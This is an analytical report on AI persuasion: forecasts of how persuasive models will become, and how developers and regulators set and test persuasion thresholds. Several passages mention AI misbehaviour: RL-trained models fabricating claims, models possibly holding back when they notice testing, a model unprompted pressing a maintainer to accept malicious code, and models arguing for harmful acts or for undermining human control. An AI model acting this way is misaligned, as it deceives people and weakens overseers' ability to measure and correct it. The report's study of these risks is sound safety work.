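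Switching from text to voice might reduce AI's lead over people. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply in the expert contests would take two minutes to say aloud. If its advantage comes from how much information it delivers, speech would remove much of that advantage.

Agents that choose whom to approach could increase the effect of each conversation without arguing any better. In the strongest conditions of the British experiments, the effect was much larger among people who initially disagreed than on average. An agent that could find such people and get them to talk would look much more persuasive. Getting them to talk is the difficult step, since people who disagree may be the least willing to start a conversation. An agent seeking signatures or donations might do better to look for sympathisers, who supplied most of the extra signatures in the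 petition experiments.

### A three-year projection

The following is this report's own projection of how much more persuasive leading models would be after three years if compute and post-training kept contributing as they have so far.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 0.7 tenfold steps. Three years at that pace is 125 times as much compute, or 2.1 tenfold steps. Across all models in the British experiments, each step added 1.59 points:

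gain from scale = 1.59 × 2.1 = 3.3 points

The largest measured gain from post-training was 3.5 points, between two releases of GPT-4o. Adding one such gain brings the total gain to 6.8 points. Starting from the 12.9-point effect in the first expert contest, AI would reach about 20 points.

The table shows how far each assumption could change the result while the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
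|---|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold step: 1.07 to 2.13 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Growth in compute: fourfold to sixfold a year | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Post-training gains of 3.5 points in three years: none to five | 3.3 | 6.8 | 20.8 |

The range for compute growth is Epoch AI's 90% interval, and varying growth within it hardly changes the projection. A slowdown would not change it much either. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them would no longer be worthwhile. Longer runs have contributed growth of about 1.4 times a year. If nothing replaced that, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year and the projection would fall by only 0.7 points.

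Most of the uncertainty comes from post-training. The two GPT-4o releases were seven months apart, so five such gains would fit into three years. But that pace is based on one update, and nobody knows whether it can be repeated. For the highest figure to be right, persuasion in the expert contests would also have to exceed 30 points, and a single conversation may not be able to move people that far.

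The contribution from scale is less certain than the first row suggests. If we use the slope for commercial models alone (0.32 points per step), scale would add only 0.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 3.9. The slopes are also based on pre-training compute, which will grow more slowly than total training compute if developers use a rising share of compute for reinforcement learning.

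Two rough checks suggest that the central figure is at least reasonable. First, the general capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, and in the Llama comparisons each index point corresponded to 0.12 to 0.26 points of persuasion. Three years at those rates would add 5 to 11 persuasion points. Second, the projection implies a gain of about one point between the first and third expert contests, which were roughly half a year apart. The measured effect didn't rise, but those experiments could easily have missed a gain that small.

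### Was Altman right?

Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends mainly on what counts as superhuman persuasion.

Altman was right that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence, if superhuman persuasion means changing more minds than expert people do in a text conversation. AI did this in an experiment that began on 16 October 2025, about two years after his post. AI hasn't clearly passed the human level in general intelligence in the same sense, since the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

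The "well before" part of Altman's forecast is harder to score. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his later forecast for general intelligence. Persuasion will have led by at least four years if general intelligence arrives in 2030, but by under two and a half years if it arrives in 2027. People can reasonably disagree about whether the shorter lead counts as "well before".

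This scoring also favours Altman because it uses a laboratory test for persuasion but ordinary work for general intelligence. If both are judged by laboratory tests, persuasion doesn't look especially early. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models outperformed people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, before any experiment had shown models beating expert persuaders.

Linch defines persuasion more broadly, which sets a much higher standard for superhuman persuasion. AI would have to be meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects, not just in argument. Linch's examples of the best include Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in personal political conversations. Linch places current AI below the median professional, so by this standard AI isn't yet superhuman at persuasion.

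Altman's forecast could then still come true, because superhuman general intelligence hasn't arrived either. But it looks doubtful, because models are already improving faster at mathematics and coding than at persuasion. They would have to surpass professional persuaders, and then the best human persuaders, before their general intelligence became superhuman.

### Other forecasts on record

Hackenburg and colleagues made a more specific prediction in their 2025 preprint. They argued that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because information drives persuasion and models can produce so much of it so quickly. Later contests bore out both the prediction and the reason for it. The AI was more persuasive than coached debaters, but its lead vanished when it had to write at human length and speed. Still, the researchers said only that this could happen and gave no date, so their prediction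 deserves less credit than a firm forecast would.

Prediction platforms asked about company ratings rather than persuasion itself. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) gave a 41% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's persuasion risk as "High" or above before safeguards by the end of the year, and another group of eight on the platform gave 40%. Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. A company can therefore make such a forecast fail by changing which risks it tracks, however persuasive its models are.

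In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that many people would fall for "super persuasive super intelligences". Tadepalli reproduces this prediction next to Altman's, but in Musk's, extreme persuasion arrives with general superintelligence instead of years before it. Musk may not have meant this as a claim about timing.

### How a general index can mislead

An index of general capability can overstate progress in persuasion. A forecaster who relied on Epoch's index would have expected Grok-3 to be about as persuasive as GPT-4.5, but Grok-3 was much less persuasive.

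A forecast based on general benchmarks can also miss progress in persuasion. A developer can improve persuasion alone, as the British researchers did when they added a reward model to the small Llama model, and the benchmark scores need not change. Wei and colleagues needed only 100 steps of reinforcement learning to bring small models acting as prosecutors close to the maximum score against a stubborn AI juror. After training, the models fabricated more claims, both as prosecutors and in tasks they weren't trained on, such as selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice.

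Persuasion could therefore rise suddenly between two versions of the same model. A forecast based on compute would not show the jump, and researchers might take months to notice it because they need new human participants. Such gains don't necessarily bring small models level with the best ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reinforcement learning made a three-billion-parameter model much more persuasive, but still less so than frontier models.

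Some tests do show persuasion improving closely in step with general capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had models try to change a simulated voter's position, with OpenAI's o4-mini always playing the voter. More capable models were clearly better at it. This is evidence that the two abilities are not completely separate, but the result depends on a single model's responses.

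Persuasion is a mixture of skills, so replacing the general index with a single persuasion score wouldn't solve the problem. When Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped their automated tests into honest persuasion and manipulation, the average rank correlation was 0.45 between tests of the same type and only 0.06 between tests of different types. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of groupings they had tried, so the split is only a reasonable guess.

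### Why effect per conversation is only part of the risk

For mass persuasion, a rough measure of harm is

lasting shift across the public = share who have the conversation × lasting effect on each of them

Chen and colleagues borrow the same two steps from political science. A person must first receive a message and only then can accept it. Forecasts of AI persuasion mostly concern acceptance.

The lasting effect is much smaller than the immediate one. When researchers recontacted participants in the expert contests a median of ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

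The table combines these results with the projection, assuming that the same proportion of the effect would last if AI became more persuasive. The 1% row is close to the response rate for Chen and colleagues' online advertisement. The 13% row is a hypothetical case in which chatbots tried to persuade everyone who used them for political information around the 2024 election, which was 13% of British voters.

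| Share who have the conversation | Lasting shift across the public at today's effect (1.9 points) | After the projected gain (2.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 0.03 points |
| 13% | 0.25 points | 0.38 points |

Three years of projected progress raises the lasting shift by about half, while reaching people through a chatbot they already use instead of an uninvited advertisement raises it thirteenfold. For mass persuasion, how many people talk to AI about politics and who controls that AI may therefore matter more than how persuasive the next model is.

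Similarly, a cheaper model lowers the cost of each conversation but doesn't make people more willing to have one. Chen and colleagues found conventional campaigning much easier to expand than chatbot campaigning, even though they estimated that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter.

The formula doesn't account for competition. If both sides of an election use equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that the advantage could then go to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. The formula is also of little use for harms that depend on persuading one well-placed person, such as an employee with access to a secure system, because reach hardly matters there and a small improvement in skill could matter a great deal.

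### Would a more general system close the gap itself?

All of this assumes that people must deliberately improve persuasion as a separate skill, but a sufficiently general AI might do that work itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI systems automating most of a leading company's research by mid-2027 and speeding it up tenfold. Such systems could design persuasion experiments, train reward models and build more realistic simulated listeners. If they had a reason to become more persuasive, the current unevenness between persuasion and other abilities might not last long.

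The reward model that improved the small Llama model used standard methods, and researchers have begun to build simulated listeners that imitate how people revise their beliefs. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* breaks each message into separate points, updates a network of linked beliefs and writes the listener's next reply. A much more capable system could presumably simulate listeners better.

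Faster research would still require data from people. Researchers need such data to check that a simulator is accurate, and an experiment on whether opinions last for ten months takes ten months. However, an AI that already talks to millions of users could collect immediate reactions quickly, so the need for human data is the smallest obstacle for the companies with the largest audiences. A more capable AI also has to get people to listen. Tadepalli treats the lack of visible AI persuasion as evidence on whether progress in checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to evaluate. So far, that evidence weighs against the idea that the gap will close on its own.

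The argument is strongest as a warning about long forecasts. Over three years of ordinary progress, post-training decisions probably account for most of the change in how persuasive models are. If AI research speeds up tenfold, the past relationship between compute and persuasion will be a poor guide to future persuasion. A gap that has lasted for years could then close within months.

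## Where should developers and regulators set thresholds for persuasion?

New post-training can make a model much more persuasive without changing its size or its benchmark scores, so a company could release such a model without realising how persuasive it is. For other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, leading companies set capability thresholds, and they add safeguards or review the release if a model reaches one. OpenAI used to grade its models on persuasion in this way but stopped in April 2025. Google added a persuasion threshold five months later.

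### OpenAI's change of policy

In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. That version tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from "low", for a risk that was not yet a significant problem, to "critical", for the greatest concern.

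The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, and persuasion isn't one of them. Nor does it list persuasion as a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, such as nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform on tests.

OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and relying on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. This approach focuses on how people use a model rather than its capabilities. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

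The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to OpenAI dropping persuasion entirely from the framework. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version, because other companies' similar frameworks lacked it. The timing also looks unfortunate in hindsight, because six months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, researchers began the first experiment in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters.

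### Google's harmful-manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, announced its threshold in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets the threshold if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

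A persuasive AI can still fall far short of this threshold. For example, an AI that moves people by 13 points on whether to return the Parthenon Marbles would not reach it, because the stakes are too low. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

For a model that reaches the threshold, Google recommends protecting the weights (the model's parameters) against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends the same level of security for its biological and cyber thresholds. Google decided against stricter, more expensive protection because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and society to have other defences.

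In April 2026, Google added a lower tier to its framework for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and some risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation, so a small effect repeated across millions of conversations has no threshold of its own.

The other gap is that Google classes manipulation as misuse, and for misuse risks it requires safeguards on a model's behaviour only when it releases the model outside the company. This threshold would therefore not cover a model that persuaded Google's own engineers to give it more access, though a separate one covers models that could evade oversight and undermine human control.

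### How Google tests for manipulation

When Google announced the threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 British adults. Some chatted with a model instructed to change their minds and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared the two groups' changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition.

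It reported the results as odds ratios. If 10% of people who read the cards switched sides, the odds of switching would be 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise them to 3.6 to 9, so about 29% would switch. If 40% of the card readers had switched, the same ratio would mean 71%. The ratio doesn't show how many extra people the model persuaded unless we also know how well the cards worked.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in how well the two models changed people's minds. Neither came near the "alert threshold", which is set below the actual threshold to warn Google before a model reaches it. Google's results don't include the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the models were.

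In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI disputes Google's reading. On one measure, the odds of a participant changing sides were more than twice as high with the newer model, but the margins of error were so wide that even this difference wasn't statistically significant. FAR.AI argues that the newer model was most likely more persuasive and that the test had too few participants to prove it.

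Suppose, for example, that two models each talk to 100 people who disagree with them, and one changes 20 minds while the other changes 30. The odds ratio is 1.7, but its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 3.3, so the difference isn't statistically significant. A test of this size could easily miss a model that persuades 50% more people. "No significant difference" is therefore weak reassurance, though it isn't evidence of a large increase either.

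Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. Over the same period, the average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the level of a human-written solution. This fits the pattern in which persuasion improves more slowly than technical skills, but it is one comparison, and the highest of several noisy ratios is an imprecise measure.

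### The study with 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, expanded Google's test to nine studies in Britain, the United States and India. They used Gemini 3 Pro in three settings:

- **Public policy:** participants discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition or give up part of a bonus as a donation.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their strategy.
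- **Health:** they chose between two food supplements and could trade part of a bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers invented all the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so afterwards. About a third read flashcards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them. For the rest, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques.

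In the policy conversations, the model used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions or got people to sign petitions, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, and maligning other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

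A threshold based on how often a model uses manipulative techniques would therefore be a poor guide to its influence. Akbulut and colleagues still recommend counting these techniques, because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails. Their measure of success has the opposite limitation, since it includes people who changed their minds because of good arguments.

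The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where it was sometimes less effective than the cards. That may be partly because the health cards, written as reviews from other users, were unusually convincing. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested only British adults on politics could miss a problem with financial advice in India.

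In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

### European rules and other companies

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how. In METR's example of a company framework based on the code, harmful manipulation is one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

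The compute threshold determines which developers have to do this work. It doesn't measure how persuasive or manipulative a model is. A separate part of the Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, European rules define manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which are difficult to measure before release.

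Anthropic's framework was among those that did not cover persuasion in April 2025, according to Mowshowitz. The company had published its own persuasion measurements a year earlier, and its models have since come first in several experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the European code in 2025, agreeing to consider manipulation whether or not their own frameworks track it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with biological and cyber risks, among the capabilities the company assesses.

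### Four ways to draw the line

A threshold could be based on training compute, general capability, a measured effect on people or a comparison with human experts. The table applies an example of each type to results from earlier experiments. The first two rows show shifts on the 100-point opinion scale, and the third shows increases in the share of people on the persuader's side.

| Trigger | Example of a line | What it would miss | What it would flag wrongly |
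|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | Llama 8B with a reward model (9.0 points) | Llama 405B without one (7.6 points) |
| General capability | 139 on Epoch's index | GPT-4.5 (15.5 points) | Grok-3 (11.8 points) |
| Measured effect | 12 points | GPT-5 with the information prompt (11.0 points) | A 43-second campaign advertisement (13.5 points) |
| Human experts | More persuasive than elite debaters | The same AI when limited to human length and speed | Every model that wins by writing more, however harmless the topic |

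A **compute** threshold is the easiest to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts and doesn't have to recruit participants. It also covers most of the models behind popular chatbots. But it can rank models in the wrong order of persuasiveness. The small Llama model that matched a GPT-4o release took about 7 × 10²³ operations to pre-train, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold, while the larger Llama model took more than three times the threshold.

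Lowering the compute threshold fourteenfold would cover the small model, but also every ordinary model of its size. A regulator could instead count the reward model's compute, since that model was a version of GPT-4o, but would need to know how the finished system chooses its replies. A compute threshold also can't distinguish two releases that differ only in post-training.

A **general capability** score has a similar problem. Grok-3 scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5 but is less persuasive, so any threshold that covers GPT-4.5 would also cover Grok-3. A low threshold could still be useful for excluding very weak models that can't write a coherent argument.

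Measuring a model's effect on people comes closest to serving the purpose of a persuasion threshold. But the Yale experiments showed that the result also depends heavily on the prompt and on the position the model has to argue. A developer could therefore get almost any model under a 12-point threshold by choosing which prompt and position to test.

The remedy is to compare models within one trial, using the same issues, prompts and kinds of participants. A developer could test each new model against the last one it cleared and order a review if the new one is clearly more persuasive. The developer would not have to say how many points are dangerous, which no experiment has established. But a series of small gains could pass unnoticed, so the trial should also include the same older model each year.

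A threshold set at the persuasiveness of human experts is easy to understand, but AI had already crossed it in typed conversation by late 2025. It therefore gives little useful warning, and it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. The result also depends on whether the AI has to write at human length and speed.

Winning a debate about pensions is different from causing severe harm, so a comparison with experts would be more informative if it tested a specific danger, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password or a pensioner to transfer savings. Professional security testers already try, with permission, to get employees to reveal passwords, so they could provide a human standard for that task.

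These designs work better together. Compute and the number of users are easy to check, so they can determine which developers have to run tests. Trials with people can then show whether a model has become more persuasive. If it has, a review should examine how, because a model that persuades more by using accurate facts calls for a different response from one that persuades more by inventing them.

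### When should a developer test again?

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google checks for changes in a model's abilities after post-training runs, not only after new pre-training. This timing is right because post-training can make a model much more persuasive. But Google first decides whether the model has improved enough to need further testing, based partly on its size and its scores on general benchmarks. An update that improved only persuasion could therefore go without a persuasion test.

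Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) shows how the policy works in practice. The model scored 1,656 on a test of professional work, compared with 1,314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google concluded that it had no important new abilities relevant to severe risks. Google cleared the model on the basis of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results and reported additional tests only for cybersecurity.

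Google may have been right, but closely related models can behave differently. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3 Flash was much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to argue for harmful acts. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) relied on results from two other models to clear its new audio models for translation and transcription. This reliance is easier to justify because translation and transcription tools mostly repeat what someone else has said.

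Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed OpenAI's 2025 revision overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune reported. Fine-tuned models may be the most important ones to test for persuasion, because someone who wants a persuasive model will probably train an existing one further.

Developers could screen each update with automated tests in which an AI plays the listener. These tests rank models inconsistently, so developers shouldn't clear a model based on a good result from just one. If scores rise sharply on any of several tests, it would be reasonable to run a trial with people.

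### What would a trial cost?

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a developer would need about 1,100 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models, and about 9,800 per model to detect a one-point difference. If people's final opinions correlate at 0.8 with their initial ones, adjusting for the initial opinions would reduce both numbers by almost two-thirds.

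If each participant cost £5, even the largest of these trials, with 19,600 people, would cost about £98,000. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford that, but it is a lot for a university group that releases a small open model. Testing several countries and subjects, as Google did, multiplies the cost.

Time is a bigger constraint for the large companies. They can measure an immediate change of opinion within days, but a lasting change takes longer to measure. A company could base its release decision on the immediate effect and contact participants again later. The later results would at least improve its next decision.

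Ethics also limits the tests. Google used invented supplements because it could not let a chatbot talk people into harming their health. Its threshold concerns severe harm in high-stakes situations, so the trials can never test for that harm directly. King says the company is still working out how to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

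### How hard should testers try?

Testing a model with one weak prompt can make it look safe, as GPT-5's poor result with the information prompt showed. Elicitation (using prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability) should at least involve trying several prompts and counting the best result.

Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers, so a test needs some margin for error. Google's standard manipulation test prompts the model with a list of techniques to use. But in the policy conversations of its large study, instructions to manipulate didn't make the model significantly more persuasive. The test's prompt may therefore not be the strongest one, and a prompt that asks for facts or a direct call to action might be more persuasive.

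Testers could go further by having a reward model choose the best of a dozen replies, or by training the model on successful conversations. This would better estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, but the developer would itself be building the dangerous system and producing data that would help others copy it. A sensible compromise would be to try such training on a few major models under tight security and test routine updates with prompts alone.

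Models may also recognise that they are being tested and hold back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a persuasion trial, a model that noticed it was talking to paid participants could argue less forcefully than usual, so its score would understate its ability.

### Willingness as well as ability

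A very persuasive model is less dangerous to release if it reliably refuses to argue for terrorism. FAR.AI tests for this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which gives a model a position and a short reply from an imaginary user, then checks whether the model tries to change that user's mind. No human participants read the harmful arguments, so the test can cover topics that would be unethical in a human trial.

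Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but in August 2025 many agreed when FAR.AI asked them to persuade someone else to commit one. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 rarely agreed, and they had also begun to refuse 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion far more often, but the rate depended on its reasoning setting and the prompt. It tried to persuade in about 90% of clearly harmful cases when set to reason briefly and in about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the task as research, lowered the rate from about 90% to 75%.

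The rate rose and fell sharply across successive releases of Gemini's Pro models, with no overall trend, so a company can't assume that a new version will refuse what the last one refused. Because this test needs no human participants, developers could run it on every release, at each reasoning setting and with several versions of the prompt.

Google's threshold concerns what a model is able to do, so it doesn't cover this problem. King notes that the company separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety. Keeping the two measurements apart makes sense, because they matter for different decisions. Refusals offer protection when a company provides a model only through its own service, but if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, others can train the refusals away, and only the underlying ability matters.

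### The case against any threshold

OpenAI's approach suggests a more basic objection, that persuasive ability may be the wrong thing to regulate. The same skill can help someone stop smoking or cheat them out of their savings. The harm depends on who uses the model, what they tell it to do and how many people it reaches. The evidence on mass persuasion supports much of this objection, since reach may matter more than how persuasive the next model is.

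A company can set rules on use that ban covert political campaigns, limit automated accounts and require a chatbot to disclose who is paying for its arguments. It can apply these rules today, without waiting for agreement on how many points of opinion change are too many. A capability threshold, by contrast, might delay a useful model while people continue to run a disinformation campaign with an older one that is nearly as persuasive.

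Under its framework, when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If they do, its own release would add little risk. That case would be easy to make for persuasion, because several companies already sell models that can out-argue experts. If every company reasons this way, the first to release a model past a threshold makes it easier for the others to do the same.

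But usage rules are hard to enforce against someone running an open model on their own computers, so the small persuasive Llama system is a problem for OpenAI's approach as well as for compute limits. Enforcement also depends on noticing misuse, which can be hard, as the covert Reddit experiment showed. A developer can see the text its model writes but often can't see where that text ends up.

Customer rules also don't apply when no customer is trying to persuade anyone. For example, a model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code when nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. Only testing the model itself could have revealed that risk beforehand. The number of users hardly matters for this kind of harm, and a threshold for persuasive ability makes more sense here than it does for election campaigns.

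Usage rules are hardest to apply to the company that owns a popular chatbot, because it writes them. It could change the chatbot's instructions to favour a candidate or a law without breaking any policy that binds its customers. A capability threshold that the company sets and checks itself wouldn't prevent this either. Outside auditors would need access to the instructions and to the model people use, and the right to retest both whenever the company changes them.
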